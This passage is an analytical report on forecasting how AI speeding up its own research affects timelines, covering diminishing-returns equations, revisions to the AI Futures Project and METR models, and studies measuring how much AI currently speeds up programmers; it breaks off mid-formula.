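AI does some of the research that improves it, and it can do more as it gets better. Forecasts based on compute treat AI mainly as a product of research, but several forecasters have modelled the feedback loop to estimate how much sooner AI would reach the coding and research thresholds with its own help.

The loop starts when AI writes more of a company's code, which lets researchers set up experiments faster. Experiments also need chips, so coding labour and experiment compute together determine the company's research effort. Research effort raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and a model trained with more effective compute can write still more of the code.

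Assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own research can move a forecast by years. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model forecast a superhuman coder about five years later than the April 2025 model had. The largest part of that change came from a lower estimate of how much AI helps with research before it can do all the coding.

### Diminishing returns

Most of these models use some version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

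rate of change of S = S^(1−β) × R

S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (It is the β of Whitfill and colleagues' theory and has nothing to do with the slope of METR's success curve.) Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

If β were zero, the same team could improve its software by the same percentage every year, whereas if β were 1, it would add a fixed amount to S each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate, so β is above zero in those industries.

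Suppose β is 0.5 and software efficiency grows 4-fold a year. S^0.5 then doubles every year, so the company has to double its research effort every year to maintain that growth rate. Now suppose AI suddenly and permanently doubles the company's effort, on top of the usual yearly doubling. The table shows how much software efficiency grows in each of the following years.

| Year | Without AI's help | With AI's help | If doubled effort doubled the growth rate for good |
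|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4-fold | 9-fold | 16-fold |
| 2 | 4-fold | 5.4-fold | 16-fold |
| 3 | 4-fold | 4.6-fold | 16-fold |

The growth rate doubles at first but soon falls back towards its old level. The company ends up permanently one year ahead of where it would have been, because its effort would have doubled within a year anyway and AI only brought that doubling forward. With the same 4-fold growth, the lead would be 20 months if β were 0.3 and six months if β were 1.

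AI would have to double the company's effort again every year to keep software growing 16-fold a year. If the company stopped adding staff and chips on the day AI doubled its effort, growth would fall to its old rate within nine months and keep falling.

The April 2025 model left this out. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that the forecasters had unknowingly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the help lasted. The last column of the table shows this case.

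Lifland had already corrected much of this in May 2025, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. In the revised version, each doubling of a company's accumulated research effort brings the same amount of progress, which is equivalent to Jones's equation. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the change delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by 13 months in the time-horizon method and 8 months in the benchmarks-and-gaps method. It was the largest of seven changes Lifland made that month. Together they moved the first median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the second from December 2028 to March 2030.

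### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model works through the loop in more detail. It first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder requires. As in the earlier 2025 model, the forecaster chooses a time horizon that AI would have to reach (125 years in Lifland's settings). The model then converts METR's trend from calendar time into effective compute, by reconstructing how fast effective compute would have grown if only people had done the research. Extending the converted trend to 125 years gives the requirement. Until the automated coder arrives, the model uses the time horizon only for this estimate. One of the developers told a reader that he would have liked to estimate the requirement in other ways too.

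Next, the model estimates what share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. The share follows an S-shaped curve through two points. It reaches 100% at the effective compute required for an automated coder, and its present level has to match the forecaster's estimate of today's coding uplift.

The model then combines human and AI coding labour across the tasks. A surplus of labour on one task makes up only slightly for a shortage on another, so the tasks that still need people limit the total. If AI did half the tasks in almost no time and the engineers moved to the other half, total coding labour would rise 2.8-fold. If AI did 90% of them, it would rise 32-fold. But many coders working in parallel are worth less than a few very fast ones. To allow for this, the model takes the square root of the increase, so 32 times the labour is worth about as much as coders working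 5.6 times as fast.

Faster coding still leaves the company short of chips for its experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland pointed out in 2025 that chips at an AI company are rarely idle, because one team's experiment runs while another team writes code. If every team finishes its code sooner, more experiments have to wait for chips. In the December model, extra code and extra experiment compute can partly replace each other, but even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a finite amount. That amount is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2-fold to 201-fold.

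Finally, the model multiplies the result by the company's research taste to get research effort, which it puts into Jones's equation. In the model with Lifland's median settings, AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only about 1.1 in December 2025.

### Why the date moved by five years

To compare the models, the team ran each one once with Lifland's median estimate for every input. The old time-horizon model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. (The old date is earlier than the median of the full simulation, August 2027, because the simulation draws every input from a wide range.) The team attributes the five years to four changes:

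| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about how the time horizon grows | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to research | about 1 year |

Both runs assume that time horizons grow superexponentially. If the old model assumes a constant doubling time instead, it gives September 2028 and the difference shrinks to just over three years.

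Very little of the delay came from new evidence about AI. The team attributes 0.6 years to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's median estimate, which is the only new evidence it quantifies. Most of the rest came from the team changing its mind about how research works. This limits how much the new date can be trusted, because the next revision of the equations could move it again. The team's range partly allows for this, with a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old median date.

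Less help from AI accounts for two years of the gap between the two models' forecasts, partly because the new model takes diminishing returns into account and partly because it predicts that AI will speed up research less on the way to a superhuman coder. About half of the difference in predicted speed-up comes from a programming error in the old model.

### The interpolation error

The 2025 forecasters had estimated the research multiplier on software progress at the start and at the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's median for the latter was 8.5 and Jurkovic's was 5.5. They needed a formula for the multiplier at every stage in between.

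A multiplier of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they intended to grow only the part above 1. If x is the share of the distance to a superhuman coder that AI has already covered, and the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the intended formula was:

multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

The code left out subtracting the 1 and adding it back, and in effect used:

multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

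| Distance covered | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The two formulas agree at both ends, so checking the ends would not have revealed the mistake. In between, the faulty formula overestimates how much AI speeds up research. It reaches a multiplier of 3 after 49% of the distance, while the intended formula reaches it after 69%.

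For example, if the whole distance would take 60 months at the 2024 pace, with software making up half of progress and compute growing as before, AI's help would cut that to 39 months with the intended formula and 31 with the faulty one. In the actual simulation, the error made the median date about nine months too early.

Even with the code corrected, the formula may be wrong, because it assumes that AI's contribution grows by the same factor with each step towards the superhuman coder. The forecasters had no data to test that assumption. The December model instead calculates the multiplier from its estimates of coding labour and compute, which gives lower values for the years before the superhuman coder.

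Evidence from 2026 suggests that those values may be too low. METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, mostly because of Anthropic's use of AI. If software normally makes up half of progress and compute grew as usual, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast, far above the 1.1 in Lifland's settings at the end of 2025. The finding has the weaknesses already described, but if even half of the speed-up is real, the team lowered its estimate of AI's early help too much, and its dates should move partway back towards the old ones.

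However, AI's help can't explain the earlier acceleration. One reader of the December post noted that the Epoch index began rising faster in 2024, at least 18 months before he thought AI was useful to researchers. A forecaster who attributes all the faster progress since 2024 to the loop would therefore overestimate the loop's strength.

### How much still depends on the curve

Forecasts from a model of the loop still depend on the shape of the time-horizon trend, which is disputed. With Kokotajlo's settings, the December model gives 2029 for the automated coder. If he replaces the superexponential curve with a constant doubling time and changes nothing else, the date moves to 2034, a shift as large as that from all the changes between the two models. If he also assumes that the horizon doubles about every four months, as it had done recently, the date is 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines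 model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reports that the date for the automated coder can fall anywhere from 2028 to 2049, depending on how much easier each doubling gets.

Kokotajlo doubts that he should keep his other settings fixed when he changes the curve. Anyone who expects constant doubling probably has a different idea of what a very long time horizon means, so they should choose a different required horizon.

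A reader of the post made a related objection. Lifland had argued that time horizons must eventually become infinite. The reader replied that this argument is about how METR's measure responds to effective compute and leaves open how much effective compute an AI needs to take over a company's coding, so it shouldn't bring the date of the automated coder forward by the full amount. Lifland answered that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that an AI can do the coding. That answer would be enough if we knew how long the horizon had to be, but Lifland's figure of 125 years is a guess. The reader's objection is therefore a good reason to expect a later date than the superexponential curve gives.

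Someone could also reject this kind of model and simply extend the trend line. Another reader thought that a similar model of computer chips, built in 1990, would have made worse predictions than Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his data up to 2010, chip progress tracked time slightly better than it tracked accumulated investment. A different reader cited Nagy and colleagues (2013), who studied 62 technologies and found that accumulated production predicted costs slightly better than time did.

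Production usually grows exponentially, so the two methods give different dates only when the growth rate of inputs changes. A straight line may therefore be good enough for forecasts up to about 2028, but forecasters who expect growth in compute and hiring to slow after that need to model the effect of the slowdown.

### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, Kwa published a smaller model that builds on the AI Futures Model but has 8 parameters instead of 33. It makes no use of time horizons and doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. It consists of two equations:

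rate of change of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

L is the company's human labour, C is its compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which that share reaches one half, and v sets how quickly the share rises from there.

The first equation is Jones's equation with research effort written out. Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks so fast that they never cause delays, and that people work only on the rest. When AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and when AI can do 99%, each gets 100 times as much. But the exponent α, which governs how much extra labour helps, is only about 0.2 at the middle of Kwa's ranges. Going from 50% to 99% automation therefore multiplies the labour on each remaining task by 50 but research effort by only 2.3. Compute has a much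 larger exponent, ζ, of about 0.7. Kwa assumes that compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which on its own nearly doubles research effort every year.

The median date for 99% automation is in 2032 (METR gives mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another). A calculation by hand gives a date close to this, September 2031. Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At the middle of his ranges, getting from 37.5% to 99% requires a 2-million-fold increase in effective compute, which takes 5.7 years at that rate.

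This calculation has no feedback loop, yet its date is slightly earlier than the model's. So in Kwa's median case, AI's help mostly makes up for ideas getting harder to find and for slower growth in staff and compute after 2029, and does not make progress much faster than it was in early 2026.

The date is much more sensitive to v. Kwa thinks that raising the automated share from 50% to 73% could take a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute. In the hand calculation, the low end of that range gives a date around the start of 2029 and the high end gives 2034. The date also depends heavily on β, which Kwa puts between 0.3 and 1, though a β of 0.9 still gives 2034.

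Kwa's two main uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks AI can do. Better data could reduce both. He suggests repeated trials of how much AI speeds up the same kind of work, or simply a yearly list of the tasks AI has taken over.

Some of his assumptions are deliberately cautious. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and the unautomated tasks hold back everything else. Another assumption, that labour and compute can replace each other more easily than in the AI Futures Model, makes the date earlier. The model doesn't separate coding from the rest of research, so its 2032 date doesn't correspond exactly to either the automated coder or an AI that replaces all researchers.

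### What the agreement proves

Kwa concludes that the results of the AI Futures Model are "fairly robust to simplifications". He also expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Kwa's model excludes superexponential growth in time horizons and still gives a date of 2032, in line with the AI Futures Model's dates in the early 2030s. This agreement answers the possible objection that the AI Futures Model's dates depend entirely on such growth. A forecaster can reject the superexponential curve and still expect AI to do nearly all AI research by about 2032.

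But the two models are not independent. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took his parameter values from other forecasting models and from asking around. Both models use Jones's equation, and both assume that the automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa also chose his compute figures for the years after 2030 to approximate those of the AI Futures Project. If automation stalls at 80% because the remaining tasks require a kind of skill that more effective compute doesn't provide, both models will be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is very little evidence about whether it will stall.

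Kwa wanted to test his model on the years before 2026, but AI automated too little research before 2025 for this to be much of a test. He spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact dates.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In both models, companies keep adding chips and staff while AI improves. In September 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists asked whether AI progress would still accelerate if companies stopped adding chips and staff. Their paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, defines such acceleration as self-sustaining.

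Suppose that in Jones's equation people and chips stay fixed, and better software raises research effort only by making AI more useful, in proportion to S^e. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(e−β). If e is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets more useful, and growth slows. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if e is larger, growth keeps accelerating. The AI Futures Model has a similar test for the period after AI has taken over all the research, when better research taste alone might keep the feedback loop going. With Lifland's settings, 38% of simulations pass this test.

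To apply the test to the present, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities and ask whether the result is above 1:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of software efficiency

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They take both to grow 3-fold a year, so the return is 1. The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that it rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). For the product to exceed 1, each index point has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

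The economists estimate that the actual figure is no more than 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is an increase of about 9% per point. The 9% is an upper limit because the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and because a gain for engineers overstates the gain for research as a whole.

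At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, AI would have to double a company's research effort about every four months if each point corresponds to a 15% increase in that effort, or about every seven months if each point corresponds to a 9% increase.

The threshold is uncertain. The economists' own review of the evidence includes an estimate that software efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold. Changing only that assumption would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9%. But the index hasn't risen any faster, so if software improves more quickly than the economists assumed, each improvement must be worth fewer index points. With training compute growing 4-fold a year, allowing for this brings the threshold back up to about 11%. At 9%, the loop would still fall short of sustaining itself, but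 by a much smaller margin.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and AI's usefulness has probably risen faster towards the end. If AI's help rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four index points, each point added 19%, which is above the threshold. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

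Even if the loop passed the test at first, it might later fail it. AI is likely to speed up some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient while the other stays the same. The whole run becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on the improved process gains almost nothing. Some improvements also have a limit, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve whatever is limiting progress.

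Progress may also stall for lack of compute. Some past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in very large training runs. If the same is true of future improvements, AI could invent better methods that the company doesn't yet have enough chips to use.

Neither of the coding thresholds nor a threefold acceleration requires a self-sustaining loop, because companies are still adding chips and staff. A temporary spurt in progress could be enough. The formal question about a threefold acceleration covers only two years, so the answer would be yes even if progress slowed again straight afterwards.

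## Measuring how much AI speeds up programmers now

A model of the feedback loop has to start from an estimate of how much AI already helps. Published results range from a 16% loss of speed to a 17-fold increase in code written. Much of this range arises because some researchers measure the time to finish a task, while others measure the amount of code or the number of finished programs. AI tools also improved greatly between early 2025 and mid-2026, so studies from different months would disagree even if they used the same method.

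Some researchers report time saved and others report speed gained. If AI saves a fraction s of the time, the coding uplift is 1/(1 − s), so a saving of 20% is an uplift of 1.25 and a saving of 75% is an uplift of 4.

### The randomised trial of early 2025

The best-controlled study is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which ran from February to June 2025. In it, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the tasks were real bug fixes and improvements that took about two hours each.

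Each developer listed tasks in advance and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because developers fixed the list before the coin flip, access to AI could not affect how they chose or divided tasks. Otherwise, they might have split one job into three when they had AI, or picked jobs that suited it.

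Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a coding uplift of 0.84. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and experts in machine learning and economics predicted even larger savings of 38% and 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80).

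The developers judged reasonably well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

AI had little to offer these developers because they knew their code extremely well, while the models lacked the unwritten knowledge that builds up around an old project. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up the ones they used. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to change it. The 0.84 estimate is now out of date, but the trial remains the best evidence that people who use AI for hours can be wrong about whether it makes them faster.

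### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger version of the trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that those ten took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These results correspond to coding uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero effect.

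METR believes its study underestimated the uplift because the people who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some declined to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people.

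METR gives no figure for this bias, but a hypothetical case shows how much the missing tasks could change the uplift. Suppose the missing tasks made up a fifth of the new developers' work, measured in hours without AI, and AI did them ten times as fast. The total time with AI would be 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 79% of the time without it, and the uplift would rise from 1.04 to 1.27. Even if AI did the missing tasks instantly, they would have to make up nearly half of all the hours for the uplift to reach 2. METR thinks the problem affects a minority of tasks and of developers, so including the missing tasks alone probably wouldn't raise the uplift above 2. Nobody measured the missing developers, so their uplift might have been much larger.

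Developers also found it harder than before to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran, or ran several agents at once. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

The refusals suggest that AI had become more useful, but people may prefer a tool because it makes work easier rather than faster. Some developers in the first trial said work took less effort with AI, even though it slowed developers down on average.

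METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, or returning to fixed tasks that it chooses itself. Until someone runs such a trial, there will be no good randomised estimate of how much the coding agents of 2026 speed up programmers.

### Code merged at AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the eightfold increase in merged code, which is code that engineers add to the company's shared codebase. The company gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, but this makes only a modest difference because output per person was flat until 2025. According to Kwa, output was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so most of the rise happened within six months.

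This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and Anthropic says that eightfold almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase. But Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline.

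Some of the extra code is also worth little. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors in April 2026, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to the job, so it did not save four years of an engineer's time.

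Even a perfect count of useful code would not give the coding uplift, because output also depends on how many hours people spend coding:

code output = coding uplift × change in coding hours

Kwa assumes that Anthropic's researchers spent half their time on code before AI. If they still do, producing eight times as much code means a coding uplift of 8. The uplift would be 23 if coding now takes 17% of their time, and 4.8 if it takes 83%. Chan and colleagues want companies to record how researchers spend their time, and those records would show which of these figures is closest.

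Epoch AI tried to measure effort instead of lines of code, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models read each merged change and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and spread those hours over the days the contributor worked on the change. It then counted the days when a core contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, which nobody could do without AI.

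Such days made up about 1% of the total in the second half of 2025, 5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8% in the second quarter. The figure for spring 2025 was 2%, but that was only two days out of 101. The increase came in the same two quarters as the steepest part of Anthropic's increase, which makes it less likely that either is a quirk of one company's records.

Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. For a typical change, the highest of the three AI judges' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The study covers only 41 people and gives no average uplift. On three quarters of working days in spring 2026, contributors still produced less than 12 hours' worth of work.

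### From code to finished software

Studies outside the AI companies have better comparison groups. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review.)

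Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.09. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average factors of 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate the effect because they treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as a general change over time instead of an effect of AI.

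Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use. Having a lot to do may lead someone both to use more AI and to submit more work, so the estimate of 1.46 could still be too high. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people didn't meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Some of the gain came from less human checking. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this measure misses faults that nobody has found yet.

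The results also help to explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, which took place entirely in large, mature projects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. Anthropic's records of merged code begin in 2021, so its codebase is probably more like the newer repositories.

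In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to find out how much of the extra code ends up in finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may use it privately.

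Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both supervised and independent agents showed these increases:

| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to the people who still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human time. In their model, unlimited output at one stage raises the output of the next stage by at most:

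(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity and θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output in the next stage. If θ were one half, the limit would be 1.26. Agents can exceed that limit only by also taking over some of the later work.

These averages give every developer equal weight. A hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a professional who goes from 100 to 300. Less active developers also gained more, so the 2.8 is probably too high for full-time engineers. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate the estimates, although Demirer and colleagues found very small effects when they ran the same analysis on two tools that don't use AI.

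Releases are an imperfect guide to an AI company's research, because most research code never becomes a public product. The closest equivalent to a release in research would be a completed experiment, and the study has no data on those. Extra software may also find few users. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces the economists checked.

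### The share of work that AI does

Companies often report what fraction of their code AI writes, but this is a poor guide to speed. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. The paper estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised output by only 3.6%. If that 29% had taken people no time, and they had spent the time saved on writing more code, output would have risen by 41%.

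Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By the same arithmetic, engineers would be five times as fast if instructing Claude and checking its work took no time. But Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck.

The share also depends on which code a company counts. Dario Amodei had earlier said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many Anthropic teams. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, this was true of a minority of teams, and AI wrote closer to 50% of merged code across the company. The later 80% figure covers all merged code but leaves out temporary scripts and experimental code, where Claude's share is probably higher.

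Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds on the most open-ended coding problems. It did so in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and counted one as a success only if the user did not have to correct the work. But employees choose which problems to give Claude, so 76% is not the share of all open-ended problems it could solve.

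To test Claude's research judgement, Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A judge model that knew how the session had ended preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The test shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but the 64% doesn't show that it is better than researchers', because those moments were picked for the researchers' poor choices.

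In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial in which Claude agents ran a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

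### What staff report

Chan and colleagues consider staff surveys one of the easiest measures for a company to collect, while randomised comparisons take much more effort. The AI Futures Project uses two surveys of Anthropic employees to estimate how fast coding uplift is growing. In September 2025, the median answer was an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By spring 2026 it was about 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. (Anthropic calls the 4 a median and dates the poll to March. The AI Futures Project calls it a geometric mean and dates it to April.)

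Anthropic's first survey drew its respondents from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, while the second covered 130 employees from across the research teams. Heavy users would normally report a larger benefit than their colleagues, so the change of sample probably hides some of the growth.

The 2026 question also covered more than coding, which makes it closer to a measure of researcher uplift. Respondents estimated how much output they produced with AI, compared with having no AI at all, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, even instant coding can only double how much of the same work they finish. An answer of 4 therefore requires AI to have sped up much of the rest of the job too, unless respondents were thinking only about coding.

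Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in METR's first trial, the estimate of 4 would fall to 2.7. That correction is only a guess, since Anthropic's employees have far more experience with AI than those developers. Kwa reports that METR's own survey, which covered a wider range of engineers and researchers, gave an average of about 2. In August 2026, Kokotajlo also estimated current coding uplift at 2 after weighing the surveys against METR's trials.

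The growth rate of uplift is less certain than its level. The AI Futures Project tracks uplift minus 1, which rose 12-fold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthens its estimate of the doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. It argues that staff bias doesn't matter much for the trend unless the bias has grown.

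That holds if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate their total speed by a constant factor. The developers in METR's first trial believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was 0.84, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing both of Anthropic's answers by 1.5 turns the first into a slowdown, and a gain that starts below zero has no doubling time. The surveys are good evidence that AI became much more useful between September and March, but they can't show whether its benefit was doubling every two months or every five.

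### How far the studies agree

| Study | Design | Quantity | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Randomised by task | Speed on fixed tasks | 0.84 times | Too low for newer or less familiar code |
| METR, from August 2025 | Randomised by task | Speed on fixed tasks | 1.22 times (returning developers), 1.04 (new) | Too low, because keen users and suitable tasks are missing |
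| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Before and after, no control group | Lines merged per person | 8 times | Too high as a measure of useful output |
| Epoch AI, spring 2026 | AI judges estimate effort | Days with over 24 hours' worth of work | 8%, up from about 1% in late 2025 | Too high as a measure of time saved |
| He and colleagues, to April 2026 | Adopters against colleagues | Pull requests per developer | 1.46 times | Unclear, because developers chose how much to use AI |
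| Demirer and colleagues, 2022–2026 | Adopters against similar developers a year earlier | Commits and releases | 2.8 times and 1.3 times | Commits too high for full-time engineers |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Self-report | Output with and without AI | 4 times | Probably too high |

All the studies except METR's first trial point to a positive effect, though the results of METR's second trial are also consistent with no effect. Their estimates of its size differ even when they measure the same thing. Lines of code per developer rose about 2.2 times in the study by He and colleagues, 8 times at Anthropic and 17 times among the GitHub users studied by Demirer and colleagues. Wordier code alone is unlikely to explain these differences, so the gain must also depend heavily on who the programmers are and what they are building.

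Most of this evidence is compatible with a coding uplift of about 1.5 to 5 at a leading AI company in mid-2026. The lower end follows if the company's engineers gain about as much from AI as those at an ordinary software company, and the upper end follows if Anthropic's merged code, corrected for wordiness, is a nearly accurate measure of uplift. A randomised trial inside such a company could narrow the range, but engineers would have to agree to spend weeks coding without AI, and METR could not persuade even people it was paying by the hour to do that.

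## From faster coding to a threefold research multiplier, and to a date

A coding uplift of 1.5 to 5 speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers have other work besides coding and share the same chips however fast they work. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa estimated how much these two limits matter, starting from the eightfold increase in merged code per person at Anthropic.

### From code to researcher uplift

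Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and combines them with a formula that economists often use for a product with several inputs:

output = code^c × other work^(1 − c)

If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and helps with nothing else, researcher uplift is M^c, where c is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. Kwa sets c to one half, so eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83.

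One half is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. He is very unsure of this figure, and the result depends heavily on it. The uplift is 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time on code, and 4 if they spent two thirds.

The formula also assumes a particular answer to how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. To test that assumption, Kwa tried a more general version:

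U = [c × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − c]^(1/(σ − 1))

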